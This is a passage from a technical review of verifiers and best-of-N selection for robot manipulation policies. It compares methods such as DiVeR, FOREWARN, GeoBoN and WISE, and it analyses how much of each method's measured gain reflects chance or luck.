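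DiVeR's advantage also depended on the type of task. On the six RoboCasa tasks that mostly involve picking up and placing objects, an outcome-blind rule did slightly better than DiVeR with each policy: KDPE with π0 (49.2% against 46.7%) and MG-Select with π0.5 (66.7% against 65.0%). DiVeR's advantage came from tasks such as turning on a tap or opening a drawer. On the four tasks with taps, switches and similar controls, it raised π0.5's success from 18.8% to 41.2%, compared with 33.8% for MG-Select. The pick-and-place comparison favors the outcome-blind rules because it uses the best of several, chosen after seeing the results, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the pick-and-place results give little evidence that outcome labels were necessary for those tasks.

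DiVeR's 3.4-point lead over its closest rival, MG-Select, could also be due to chance. If all three repetitions count as separate trials, each RoboCasa average covers 1,080 trials, and the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 4 points. DiVeR's gain over uniform selection with π0.5 is far larger than that.

The outcome-blind rules may also have been weaker than in their original form. π0 and π0.5 don't produce token probabilities, so the experimenters replaced MG-Select's score with a density ratio between ordinary samples and samples generated from masked input. The policies were frozen, so they didn't get the masked-input training that Jang and colleagues had found helpful. KDPE had at most 32 samples instead of 100, and it had to estimate density over whole action chunks, which have many more dimensions than a single action. Tuning may also have favored DiVeR,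 because the experimenters tuned its settings on RoboCasa with π0.5, the simulated comparison where it gained most. In the three remaining comparisons, which used settings fixed in advance, DiVeR gained between 4 and 6 points over a single sample.

The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 13.6 points over a single sample and 3.4 over the strongest baseline, but these figures come from different experiments. The 3.4-point gain is over MG-Select on RoboCasa. The 13.6-point gain is from a real Franka arm, where π0.5 succeeded in 56 of 96 trials alone, 63 with an equally weighted verifier, and 69 with DiVeR. The interval for DiVeR's gain over the policy alone runs from about 0 to 27 points. The cause of this gain, the largest in the paper, is also the least clear, because the experiment included neither uniform selection nor an outcome-blind rule.

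The paper also compares DiVeR with RoboMeter, a general vision-language model that estimates task progress from video. With π0.5 on RoboCasa, RoboMeter reached 50.1%, which is 4.6 points below DiVeR but 6 points above uniform selection. RoboMeter had an apparent advantage because it received images from a simulated run of each candidate. But images of one short chunk may show little progress, and they don't show whether this policy usually fails from that point on, which DiVeR learned from the policy's own record.

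### Features borrowed from the policy

DiVeR's verifier has only about 66,000 parameters, which might suggest that judging actions takes a much simpler model than generating them. But its inputs are internal features that the policy computes while generating each candidate, so the policy has already processed the images and the instruction. The paper reports how success on RoboCasa changes with other inputs:

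| Input to the verifier | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and raw actions | 32.4% | 50.2% |
| Images and the policy's features | 37.4% | 54.6% |
| The policy's features alone | 38.1% | 54.7% |

With π0, the verifier does no better than uniform selection (33.0%) unless it can use the policy's features. With π0.5, a verifier using only images and raw actions beats uniform selection by 6 points, so outcome labels can help without the policy's features, though less than with them. The choice of layer also matters, as features from the last layer of π0.5's action-generating part gave 54.7%, while those from the middle layer gave 44.1%, the same as uniform selection.

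These results fit the narrow claim that a model may contain information about its own outputs that its sampling doesn't use. π0.5's features evidently distinguish better candidates from worse ones, yet the policy samples both. A classifier needed 540 labelled attempts to learn which features indicate success, however, and the policy had been trained to imitate demonstrations, which gave it no information about which of its own movements would fail.

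### A fast verifier with two candidates

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* tests a similar verifier, HDH, with only two candidates per decision. HDH predicts the probability that an episode will succeed if the robot executes a candidate's first eight actions and the frozen π0.5 policy then continues alone. It has 845,000 parameters and also uses the policy's processed images, but it takes the raw actions as input. A summary of up to three earlier decisions helps it detect whether the robot has already completed part of the task.

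On four LIBERO tasks with 600 trials per method, the policy alone succeeded in 78.8% of trials, choosing a candidate uniformly at random in 77.5%, and HDH in 82.3%. The candidates are independent samples, so the first two figures estimate the same success rate and can be pooled. HDH exceeded the pooled rate by 4.2 points, with an interval of about 0 to 8. Without the summary of earlier decisions, HDH succeeded in 80.3% of trials.

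HDH can't have gained by choosing the more typical of two candidates, because each is as close to the other and a density rule would always tie. It could still have gained by avoiding actions unlike those in its training data, as TACO does. The experiment has no selector that would test for this.

Two general models, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, also chose between the candidates, using images, recent history and the numerical commands. Neither averaged higher than HDH, although GPT-5 had only 60 trials. This suggests that a record of one policy's successes and failures can be more useful for this task than much broader knowledge. The result may also reflect how hard it is to infer a movement from a list of numbers.

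The real-robot gain is larger. On a Franka arm, success rose from 67 to 101 of 150 trials, which is very unlikely to be chance. For placing a plush toy on a plate, it rose from 64% to 94%. A perfect judge choosing once between two independent attempts, each with a 64% chance of success, would succeed 1 − 0.36² = 87% of the time. But an episode can include up to 75 choices, so small advantages can add up. With the policy alone, the robot sometimes closed the gripper before reaching a distant toy, while with HDH it kept approaching. The real-robot test had no baseline that chose uniformly at random among the candidates, but this matters less than it did for systems that resample or vote, because HDH doesn't alter the candidates.

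The main complication is that the policy and the verifier learned from different data. In simulation, the policy's fine-tuning used ten demonstrations per task, while each task's verifier learned from 80 later attempts, including failures, which imitation doesn't use. The verifier's gain shows that this experience is useful for choosing actions, but the policy might also have improved if it had learned from the same attempts.

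### A fixed pool of driving decisions

Once two selectors choose different actions, the robot ends up in different states and they no longer choose from the same candidates. Researchers can avoid this by scoring a fixed set of outputs. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for driving. For each of 401 traffic scenarios, a policy generated six answers, each with written reasoning and a proposed action. Several judges chose from the same six answers, as did a random selector and an oracle that always took the answer with the highest human rating. Because every answer has a rating, researchers can measure directly how much better selection could improve results, without having to restore a physical state.

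The final judge chose answers that humans rated 78.6 out of 100 on average. It outperformed its previous version and LingoJudge, an earlier model that compares an answer with human-written reasoning. It did about as well as a stronger judge that also had human-written reasoning to compare with.

This is only a parallel to motor control. The judge checks whether the reasoning matches the visible scene and whether the proposed action is safe and follows the instruction. It doesn't have to predict whether a slippery object will stay in a gripper, and nobody drives the chosen route. Human experts also helped refine the judge's scoring rules, which gives it an advantage on a test scored by similar ratings. A verifier trained on closeness to demonstrations has much the same advantage when the test measures action error.

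The same work shows that a judge's accuracy can depend closely on the outputs it learned from. The first compact judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings on mostly ordinary driving scenes, but only 0.07 on harder scenes with answers from an improved policy. Zhou and colleagues looked for cases where the judge was uncertain or inconsistent when building the harder set, which probably exaggerates the drop. After they revised the scoring rules with human experts and trained a new compact judge, the correlation on the harder scenes rose to 0.74.

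## Judging actions by their predicted outcomes

The verifiers described so far score a proposed action directly from an image. Some systems instead use a predictive model to generate the outcome of each candidate action, then score that outcome with an evaluator. The evaluator can judge a picture of the result as if the robot had already acted, but the picture may be wrong.

An error in either step can make the ranking wrong. Suppose one candidate action would hold the pepper and the other would drop it, the predictor shows the right outcome 80% of the time, and the evaluator judges a picture correctly 90% of the time. The verdict on a candidate is right if both steps are right or both are wrong, so its probability of being right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If errors are independent and the system breaks ties at random, it also picks the better candidate 74% of the time. A perfect evaluator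 would raise this only to 80%, and a perfect predictor would raise it to 90%.

Some prediction errors are harmless. If every predicted picture is slightly too dark, the ranking of candidate actions stays the same. But if the predictor shows a successful grasp for every candidate, even a perfect evaluator cannot tell which ones would fail.

### Choosing among described futures

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) present a system of this kind called FOREWARN. They tested it on a real Franka arm with three tasks: picking up a cup, picking up a bag of chips, and moving a fork into a bowl. The arm can do each task in several ways, and the instruction determines which is right. For example, a robot serving water to a guest should hold the cup by the handle and keep its gripper out of the water.

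The policy, trained on 100 demonstrations per task, samples 100 motion plans, which the system groups into six candidates. A *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene changes in response to actions, then predicts the result of each candidate as a series of *latent states*, compact lists of numbers that summarise the scene. Wu and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters to turn each series into a sentence describing what happens, such as the robot grasping the cup by the handle. The same model then uses the instruction and the six descriptions to pick a plan.

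The table gives average success over the three tasks. The changed instructions redefine success, for example by stating that the cup's handle is covered with oil.

| Selector | Sees predicted states | Original instructions | Changed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | – | 20% | 40% |
| FOREWARN | Yes | 73% | 70% |
| Vision-language model without descriptions | Yes | 57% | 33% |
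| Small success classifier | Yes | 73% | 10% |
| Vision-language model with descriptions | No | 27% | 33% |

The paper reports 20 trials per task, but every rate is a multiple of 10% and the stated errors match 10 trials. Even with only 10 trials per task, the interval for FOREWARN's gain under the original instructions runs from about 32 to 75 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck.

A better explanation for part of the gain is that the policy never receives the instruction. Its only inputs are camera images and the arm's own position, which don't indicate whether to grasp the cup by the handle or the rim. Its success rate was 30% when the instruction called for the handle and 50% when it called for the rim, because it grasps the rim more often. FOREWARN uses the instruction to select a grasp, and a policy that also received it might have closed some of the gap.

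Wu and colleagues didn't test a random choice among the six candidates. Grouping the plans could change the success rate by itself, because it gives a rare grasp the same chance as a common one. The version without a world model is a partial control for this, since it chose among candidates produced in the same way but its descriptions were mostly wrong. It did little better than the policy alone under the original instructions, so grouping probably explains little of FOREWARN's gain.

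Under the original instructions, a small classifier did as well as FOREWARN when given the predicted states, so judging these outcomes for a fixed goal evidently doesn't take a large model. The classifier failed when the goal changed because it had learned the old definition of success. The vision-language model judges outcomes in words, so it could apply a new definition without new labels.

### Which step makes the errors

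Wu and colleagues measured how accurately different systems described the result of a plan. FOREWARN's descriptions, which used the world model's predictions, were right about 82% of the time. A vision-language model trained on the same descriptions, but given the current image and the planned actions as text, was right 37% of the time. This suggests that predicting the result is the hard part, although the second model was also trained with a tenth of the learning rate and with its weights compressed to four bits.

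FOREWARN also replaced the predicted states with states computed from what actually happened. Accuracy rose only to 85%, so most of the remaining errors came from describing the outcome rather than predicting it. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 not trained for this task, was right only 52% of the time even with real images of the outcome. Judging a finished movement can also be difficult when success depends on which part of a cup the gripper touches.

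The paper nevertheless attributes most failures to the world model. Separate tests of each step support this only weakly. The world model was accurate in 78% of cases, the descriptions in 80%, and the final reasoning in 93% under the original instructions. In 83% of cases, the complete system correctly judged whether a plan would succeed. This exceeds the world model's accuracy because a wrong detail in a prediction doesn't always change the verdict.

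Wu and colleagues appeal to the idea that verification is easier than generation. They divide generating good behaviour into predicting the outcomes of actions and verifying how well those outcomes fit the instruction, so they count prediction as generation and use "verification" only for judging outcomes. A verifier in the best-of-N sense has to both predict outcomes and judge them, which means their claim can be true even if judging actions is hard.

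The FOREWARN paper also argues that its method needs only limited data because verification is easier to learn. The experiment doesn't test this, because the policy learned from 100 trajectories per task, while the world model and the vision-language model learned from 300. Those 300 included the policy's own successes and failures, with handwritten descriptions.

### Actions and predictions from one model

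FOREWARN adds a separate world model to an ordinary policy. A world action model doesn't need a separate one because it generates each action chunk together with a prediction of the result. Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video-generation model, also produces a value, its own estimate of the return. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, each sample contains 32 actions, a predicted image and a value. To plan, the model draws several samples and picks the one with the highest value. The robot executes the first 16 actions from that sample and takes a new image, and then the model samples again.

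Choosing actions by this value has so far helped little. In *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification*, Zhao, Cho and colleagues (2026) report that Cosmos Policy succeeded on RoboCasa 66.3% of the time with one sample and 66.1% when it chose among eight by value. On LIBERO-Long, success rose from 97.5% to 98.1%.

Their own rule, GeoBoN, needs no training and ignores the task. Many robots have one camera facing the scene and another on the wrist, and the model predicts an image for each. If both predictions show the same three-dimensional scene, distances computed from one should agree with distances computed from the other. A fixed geometry model estimates the distance to each point in the main view, d₁, and the distance implied by the wrist view, d₂. The candidate's error is the average of

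|log(d₂/d₁)|

over the points that both views cover, and the robot executes the candidate with the lowest error. A point whose two distances differ by 10% contributes about 0.1.

GeoBoN filters out incoherent predictions, but it can't detect success, because a predicted image of a dropped pepper can be perfectly consistent. It helps only if the model tends to produce worse actions when it produces incoherent images.

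WISE combines such plausibility checks with a judgement of the outcome. Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, give each candidate three scores between 0 and 1 and add them:

- Action quality, which falls when commands exceed the robot's limits or change too abruptly.
- Consistency, which compares the proposed actions with the motion visible in the predicted images.
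- Task progress, which RoboMeter estimates from the last predicted image and the instruction.

The consistency score compares the proposed actions with those inferred by an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers which action led from one image to the next. The score is ½e^(−L) + ½G, where L is the average difference between inferred and proposed movements, in standard deviations, and G is the fraction of steps on which the gripper commands agree. A candidate with L = 0.5 and G = 0.9 scores about 0.75.

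The table shows success rates in percent. Zhao, Cho and colleagues ran the tests with eight candidates, and Ahmed and colleagues ran those with four. Future consensus, another outcome-blind rule, compares each predicted future with the others.

| Model | Simulated tasks | Candidates | One sample | Future consensus | GeoBoN | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | RoboCasa | 8 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 68.4 | – |
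| X-WAM | RoboCasa | 8 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 82.5 | – |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Long | 8 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 98.3 | – |
| Motus | RoboTwin 2.0 | 8 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 89.9 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | RoboLab | 4 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| DreamZero | LIBERO | 4 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 78.3 |

Neither paper reports results for choosing among the candidates at random. This omission matters less than it did for RoboMonkey, because the model draws each candidate the same way as the single sample, so the single-sample rate can stand in for the missing result.

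GeoBoN's gains are small but fairly consistent. The paper's confidence intervals exclude zero in all its main comparisons with eight candidates, though some only barely do. The interval around Cosmos Policy's 2.1-point gain is oddly lopsided, running from 0.6 to 7.3. Despite the average gain, X-WAM fell from 96.7% to 92.1% on tasks with doors and drawers, perhaps because there was little left to improve.

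GeoBoN also achieved only 7% to 22% of the possible reduction in trajectory error. Zhao, Cho and colleagues measured this against an oracle that always picked the candidate with the lowest error. On RoboCasa, GeoBoN's choice had a lower error than the first candidate in about 43% of randomly chosen decisions. Random selection among the eight candidates would improve on the first about as often (44%), because it would keep the first one time in eight and find a better one in about half of the other cases. GeoBoN's average error was slightly lower, however.

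A check that requires less computation identified decisions where GeoBoN was more useful. It compares the gripper's apparent direction of motion in the first predicted image with the direction the proposed actions would move it. If the two differ by more than about 100 degrees, the system draws more samples and applies GeoBoN. At these decisions on RoboCasa, GeoBoN reduced the error in 64% to 67% of cases. Across all five main comparisons, this version kept about three quarters of the gain in success while drawing extra samples at 26% of decisions.

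WISE's largest gain comes from few trials. On RoboLab, success rose from 3 to 12 of 50 episodes, and the interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 32 percentage points. The low baseline may be partly bad luck, since a model with a true success rate of 12% would succeed in three or fewer of 50 episodes about 13% of the time. WISE succeeded in two more episodes than the next-best methods. On LIBERO, with 2,000 episodes per method, it beat a single sample by 3.2 points, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.8, but its 0.9-point lead over RoboMeter alone could easily be due to chance.

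On RoboLab, selecting by action quality alone gave 10% success, by consistency alone 16%, and by task progress alone 20%. Selecting by consistency, which measures only whether actions match predicted images, achieved about half of WISE's gain without using the instruction, although differences of a few episodes are weak evidence here.

The three scores also picked the same candidate in 7.8% of RoboLab decisions and 7.0% of LIBERO decisions, compared with 6.25% for three independent random choices among four candidates. The scores may measure unrelated qualities, in which case adding them makes sense, or some may be mostly noise. States that aren't mixed also have no correct choice for the scores to agree on.

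### Does the action match the prediction?

A predicted image can show success even though the action paired with it would fail. Ahmed and colleagues give an example in which the predicted banana stays near the gripper, but the real movement pushes it away. Selecting the most promising image makes this problem worse, because a candidate may look best due to an error in the prediction.

The same problem arises in planning with a world model that takes actions as input. The usual method prefers the action sequence whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, but *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) points out that this leaves the intermediate steps unchecked. It adds a check called cycle action consistency. An inverse dynamics model infers an action from each predicted change, and that action should match the one the planner proposed. If the planned action pushes a block left but the prediction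 shows the block sliding right, the inferred action won't match. WISE applies the same comparison to actions and images that one model generates together.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) uses a similar check against plans that score well only because of the world model's mistakes. On Reacher, where an arm must reach a target, the check raised success from 37% to 41%. Such gains come from identifying unreliable predictions. A plan that the model correctly predicts will fail still passes the check, so the planner also needs a separate score for how well a plan achieves the goal.

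The inverse model can also make mistakes. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) applied an inverse model to the output of a system that predicts what a moving robot will see. The inverse model's error in estimating forward motion was 0.35 metres larger on generated images than on real ones, which could reflect mistakes by the inverse model or the prediction system. The paper treats this result as exploratory because the inverse model had failed an earlier accuracy check. Longer gaps between images cause further errors. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) found that, with images ten steps apart, its inverse model predicted actions far less accurately on two of its tasks than always guessing the average would. WISE avoids such gaps by using predicted images only one or two steps apart.

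VERITAS, a method by Zhang and Shah, compares actions with a drawn path instead of a predicted result. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a vision-language model generates the path as a visual trace, and the method compares it with each sampled action chunk projected into the image. Measuring how far a movement strays from the right path is easy, but a model that draws that path has already generated a rough version of the movement, so this kind of judging depends on a second generator.

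### Is it easier to work backwards?

In *World Action Verifier*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explicitly claim that inferring an action can be much easier than predicting the next state, particularly when labelled data are scarce. A *forward model* predicts the next state from a state and an action, while an inverse model infers the action from both states. The paper does not claim that recognising a good action is easier than producing one.

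Their argument starts from Bayes' rule:

p(next state | state, action) ∝ p(next state | state) × p(action | state, next state).

A correct prediction must show a next state that is plausible and that the given action could produce. A model can learn plausibility from ordinary video without action labels, which is far more abundant than robot data. Learning to infer the action requires labels, but the inference may depend on only a small part of the scene. For example, the gripper's position can show how the robot moved, regardless of how many other objects are on the table.

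For a simple linear system, they derive a lower bound on how much larger the forward model's expected squared error is than the inverse model's:

[(dₛ + dₐ)/(2d_z) × dₛ/dₐ] × [σₛ/(λσₐ)]² × [(n − 2d_z − 1)/(n − dₛ − dₐ − 1)].

Here dₛ is the number of values that describe the state, dₐ the number in the action, and d_z the number in the relevant part of the scene. σₛ is the noise in the next state, σₐ is the uncertainty in recovering the action, λ is the largest factor by which an action error can grow into a state error, and n is the number of training examples. With 100 state values, 5 action values, 10 relevant values, 200 examples and a middle factor of 1, the forward model's error is at least about 200 times as large.

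Much of this advantage comes from how the two models are compared. To express both errors in the same units, Liu and colleagues pass the inferred action through the true dynamics and compare the resulting states. Only the forward model has to learn those dynamics. The inverse model also receives as input the next state, which the forward model has to predict. Because the error is averaged over the whole state, adding irrelevant objects reduces the measured effect of an error in the action.

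The tests in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, have the same structure. The inverse model was given the states before and after a move and inferred the action, which the simulator then executed. It was consistently more accurate than the forward model, and the gap was widest when training data were scarce. Adding objects or floor tiles that changed colour at random made the forward model less accurate but barely affected the inverse model. These tests support the claim as stated, but a robot choosing its next action doesn't yet have the image from after the move.

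The complete system makes up for this by generating plausible future states with a video model. The inverse model infers an action for each state, and the forward model predicts where that action would lead. A large difference between the generated state and the prediction suggests that the forward model is wrong. The robot executes the action with the largest difference because its result should be the most useful new training data. A robot using best-of-N selection to complete a task would try to avoid such an action. Liu and colleagues report that their method made the world model learn twice as efficiently from data and improved policies trained with that model by more than 22%, but these gains come from choosing useful training data rather than actions likely to complete a task.

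An easy inverse problem would also help a generator, which could imagine the pepper in the gripper and infer the movement that leads there. Liu and colleagues note that some policies already work this way. Judging a proposed action by its predicted result requires solving the forward problem, which they argue is harder. Their asymmetry therefore doesn't support the claim that judging actions is easier than generating them, and it might even favour the generator. That depends largely on how hard it is for the generator to first imagine a future that is both reachable and useful for the task.

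## Executing every candidate from the same state

Restoring a saved simulator state before executing each candidate gives researchers its actual outcome instead of a predicted one. They can then tell whether a selector failed because the policy proposed no better action or because the verifier missed one.

Yuan and colleagues ran this experiment with the world action model Cosmos Policy on four RoboCasa tasks: opening a door, closing a door, moving an object from the counter to the sink, and turning off a stove.

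### Forty-eight saved states

The policy attempted each task three times, and Yuan and colleagues saved the state at the first four decisions of each attempt. In each of these 48 states, the model sampled 16 candidates. The simulator executed the first 16 of each candidate's 32 actions, and then the same policy took over, with the same sequence of random seeds for every candidate, until the task succeeded or time ran out. This gave 768 continuations. Yuan and colleagues fixed the scoring rules before matching scores to outcomes, so they couldn't choose rules that happened to fit.

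In 32 of the 48 states all 16 candidates succeeded, and in 10 they all failed. Only 6 states were mixed, with between two and four good candidates each, or 17.7% on average. The headroom is therefore

6/48 × (1 − 0.177) = 0.125 × 0.823 ≈ 0.103,

which matches the difference between uniform selection (68.9%) and the oracle (79.2%).

Three judges scored the same candidates. The first used the value that Cosmos Policy generates with each sample. The second was a general vision-language model that received the current and predicted images and gave the probability that the task was more complete in the predicted one. The third measured how similar the two images were, which has no obvious connection with success. The table also includes a later test with 64 states.

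| Selector | Success, 48 states | Recovered share | Success, 64 states | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 68.9% | 0% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Learned value | 66.7% | −21% | 51.6% | 15% |
| Vision-language model | 66.7% | −21% | 50.0% | −2% |
| Image similarity | 68.8% | −1% | 50.0% | −2% |
| Oracle | 79.2% | 100% | 59.4% | 100% |

In the six mixed states, the learned value and the vision-language model never picked a good candidate, and image similarity picked one once. Yuan and colleagues also computed the AUC, here the probability that a good candidate scores higher than a bad one from the same state. It was 0.54 for the learned value and 0.40 for both the vision-language model and image similarity. Random scoring would give 0.5.

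Six states are too few to show that any of these judges is worse than chance. If the six choices were independent, random selection would have a 31% chance of missing all six times. But the states aren't independent, since five came from the stove task, four of those from a single attempt. Leaving out one attempt at a time gives a headroom between 4.0 and 11.2 points.

### Whole chunks from later in the task

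The 64-state test avoids some of these problems. Yuan and colleagues took the state at one randomly chosen decision from each of 16 episodes per task, and these states covered early, middle and late parts of the episodes. The robot also executed all 32 actions in a chunk before making a new observation, so the predicted image showed the moment the chunk ended.

Of the 1,024 continuations, 514 succeeded. In 13 of the 64 states, some candidates succeeded and others failed. These mixed states included at least two from each task, and about 55% of their candidates succeeded. Always choosing a successful candidate in the mixed states would raise the overall success rate by 13/64 × 0.452, or 9.2 percentage points, over choosing at random.

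The learned value picked a good candidate in 8 of the 13 mixed states, where uniform selection would average 7.1. Its recovered share is

(51.56 − 50.20)/(59.38 − 50.20) ≈ 15%.

That 15% amounts to less than one extra success. In one state, several candidates tied for the top learned value, and the tie-breaking rule was to take the first. Breaking ties at random instead lowers the learned value's success rate to 50.3% and its recovered share to about 1%. When Yuan and colleagues resampled the episodes, the gain over uniform selection ranged from −2.8 to 5.8 points.

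Mixed states were rare in both tests, making up 12.5% and 20% of decisions. An older test in the same paper found 11 mixed states among 384 (2.9%), but it used four candidates per state and restored the simulator less completely. Because mixed states are rare, *DiVeR* gives more weight to training states where the candidates disagree.

Mixed decisions can matter over a whole task even if they are rare. A 500-step episode allows about 30 decisions, each covering 16 actions. If one decision in eight were mixed, a full-length episode would contain about four chances to choose well.

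### Selection over whole episodes

Yuan and colleagues also let each of 17 selectors control the robot for whole episodes, choosing among four candidates at every decision. They tested 24 tasks, with at least 50 trials each. The policy alone succeeded in 65.9% of trials, and the selectors succeeded in 64.3% to 66.8%. The learned value did best, but the interval for its 0.9-point gain (−1.5 to 3.2) includes zero, as do the intervals for all the other selectors.

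Three further rules accidentally provided a good control. They measured motion or colour in a way that couldn't vary with the input they received, so they gave all four candidates identical scores and always took the first. They succeeded in 65.8% to 66.0% of trials, about as often as the best image-based rules and more often than many of the others. Differences of about a point between selectors therefore mean very little here.

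Two of the vision-language judges, which scored each predicted image, also often produced ties. One gave all four candidates the same score in 60% of decisions, and the other did so in 79%. The robot then took the first candidate, as it would have without a judge. Some of these ties may have been software failures, because the program could record a zero when it couldn't read the model's answer.

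The judges also received little visual information. Cosmos Policy predicts a single future moment, so judges designed for video received one image repeated several times or several decoded copies of the same moment. Predicted images for different candidates in the same state differed by only 0.6% in pixel values on average. These trials show that the judges didn't help much as used, but they are a poor test of how well a vision-language model could judge a clear video of each outcome.

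### More spread without better candidates

If the candidates are too similar, an obvious remedy is to pick more varied ones. Yuan and colleagues tried this with 32 stored candidates from each of the 48 states. They started with the most unusual candidate and repeatedly added the one farthest from those already chosen.

Sets of four chosen this way had 36% more spread than the first four samples, but oracle success stayed at 72.9%. For sets of eight, spread rose by 21% and oracle success stayed at 77.1%. Uniform selection did slightly worse with the wider sets, so the headroom grew. Headroom can therefore grow just because the average candidate is worse.

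In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch with the same model and simulator. They executed eight candidates twice from each of 263 states. In 215 states (82%), every run had the same outcome, and the candidates were on average farther apart than in the other states. Much of this difference in spread came from the task of turning on a stove, and it disappeared when they measured spread relative to the size of the movements. With either measure, the distance between candidates didn't show whether the choice between them mattered.

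However, all of these candidates were very similar. Changing Cosmos Policy's sampling settings left the variation among candidates for the same decision below 0.5% of the variation across decisions. The wider sets were just the most varied selections from these similar candidates, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from candidates that differ substantially.

### Good candidates or lucky ones

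Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, measured the distance between the robot's gripper positions after it executed different candidates from Cosmos Policy. The median distance was between 1.5 and 3.5 millimetres. Differences this small sometimes decide whether a grasp holds, but they also slightly change the next camera image, which affects everything the policy does afterwards. A candidate can therefore succeed because the rest of the episode happened to go well.

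If each candidate is executed only once, an oracle can't distinguish a good candidate from a lucky one. Suppose all 16 candidates in a state have the same 50% chance of success. At least one will almost certainly succeed, so the measured headroom is about 50 points, even though no candidate is better than another. The six mixed states in the 48-state test could be like this. If every candidate in such a state had the same 17.7% chance, at least one of the 16 would succeed 96% of the time.

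Yuan and colleagues repeated one continuation four times and got the same result each time. But the runs used the same random seeds, so they show that the simulator is repeatable, not that the candidate would succeed again under other seeds.

Gao and colleagues tested whether luck explained the oracle's gains by running several continuations of each candidate with different seeds. Their *held-out oracle* picks the candidate with the most successes in some continuations, and they score that choice on a different one. They first repeated the original procedure on three RoboCasa tasks and got a similar result, with the ordinary oracle raising success from 46% to 58%. They then ran four more continuations per candidate. The ordinary oracle gained 10.2 points on average, but a held-out oracle using three outcomes per candidate gained only 0.9. The held-out oracle gained nothing on the task of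 turning off the stove, which had supplied five of the six mixed states.

The held-out figure is probably too low, because three runs give a noisy estimate of a candidate's true chance of success. Gao and colleagues therefore ran 17 continuations per candidate on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO tasks with altered starting conditions. They estimate that between 24% and 52% of the ordinary oracle's gain is real for Cosmos Policy, and between about a third and two thirds for two other world action models, Flex-π and Fast-WAM. The low end of each range comes from the held-out oracle. The high end comes from an oracle that chooses candidates and is scored on the same 17 runs, so it still includes some luck.

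Liu, Sun and colleagues saw the same effect with two runs per candidate. Choosing and scoring on the same two runs gave a gain of 7.1 points, but scoring the choice on a run that hadn't influenced it gave 1.4. Resampling whole episodes gave an interval of −0.25 to 3.4 points for the smaller gain. In 20 states, one candidate succeeded twice while another failed twice, but shuffling the candidates' labels between runs produced about 15 such states by chance.

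The table compares the gains over uniform selection, in percentage points, for Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa.

| Test | States | Candidates | Runs per candidate | Oracle, scored on the runs it saw | Oracle, scored on a new run | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, early decisions | 48 | 16 | 1 | 10.3 | – | −2.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, whole chunks | 64 | 16 | 1 | 9.2 | – | 1.4 |
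| Gao and colleagues | 84 | 16 | Up to 5 | 10.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | 263 | 8 | 2 | 7.1 | 1.4 | −1.7 |

These results change how to interpret the recovered share. A judge that scores actions before execution can't predict the outcome of later random draws, so it should be compared only with an oracle that can't either. If 24% to 52% of the headroom in the 64-state test were real, as on LIBERO-Plus, a perfect judge would gain 2.2 to 4.8 points. The learned value's 1.4-point gain would then be 29% to 62% of what was possible, instead of 15%. This is only an illustration, since the benchmarks differ and the 1.4-point gain may be luck.

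Luck also distorts the AUC. If some candidates count as good only because their continuations went well, even a judge that scored each candidate by its exact chance of success would often rank a "good" one below a "bad" one. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems.

Other researchers who branch from saved states allow for this uncertainty. *RESCUE* (2026) is a method for deciding whether an alarm during a robot's run justifies intervening. It estimates the chance of success from several seeded continuations, using a low value from the plausible range. By its formula, one success in one continuation gives an estimate of about 60%, not 100%.

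A simulator fault could also affect such experiments. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that RoboCasa sometimes returned corrupted camera images after a reset without reporting an error. This happened in under 1% of ordinary episodes, but in up to 65% of episodes with a planning method that ran extra predictions for each decision. They saw no corruption in 40 episodes of simple best-of-N selection, so the fault probably had little effect on the results above.

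### Whether the picture or the judge is at fault

Even with luck removed, a candidate may be missed because of an error in the predicted image or in the judge's assessment. Yuan and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they hadn't saved images of each candidate's actual outcome.

Gao and colleagues could execute every candidate from the same state. To make the candidates differ enough, they shifted the policy's own chunk by roughly 2, 5 or 10 centimetres in each of six directions. The shifted candidates were worse than the original on average, but the best one was 4.5 to 16 points better in most of their tests, and most of this gain remained in new runs. On a test set of such candidates, choosing by Cosmos Policy's value and choosing at random both did 8 to 10 points worse than the policy's own chunk, while the held-out oracle did 11 points better. Near-identical candidates therefore can't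 be the only reason the value failed.

Lack of experience doesn't fully explain the failure either. The original value had learned only from demonstrations, so Gao and colleagues trained it further on 1,200 of the policy's own attempts. It became good at comparing different states, and about 90% of the time it gave a higher value to a state that led to success than to one that led to failure. But it still couldn't reliably rank candidates within one state, which Gao and colleagues attribute to a training target dominated by differences between states. Its scores were also noisy. When it scored the same candidates twice with different random seeds, it chose the same one both times in only 15% to 27% of cases, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

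The information was at least partly available inside the model. Gao and colleagues trained a linear predictor to rank candidates from the model's internal representation of the imagined future, using the outcomes of executed candidates as labels. Averaged over 11 conditions on RoboCasa, its rank correlation with real success was 0.19, compared with 0.01 for the model's value. The same kind of predictor reached 0.15 when it received the real future instead. So for these candidates, the model's value did not capture differences that were present in its prediction.

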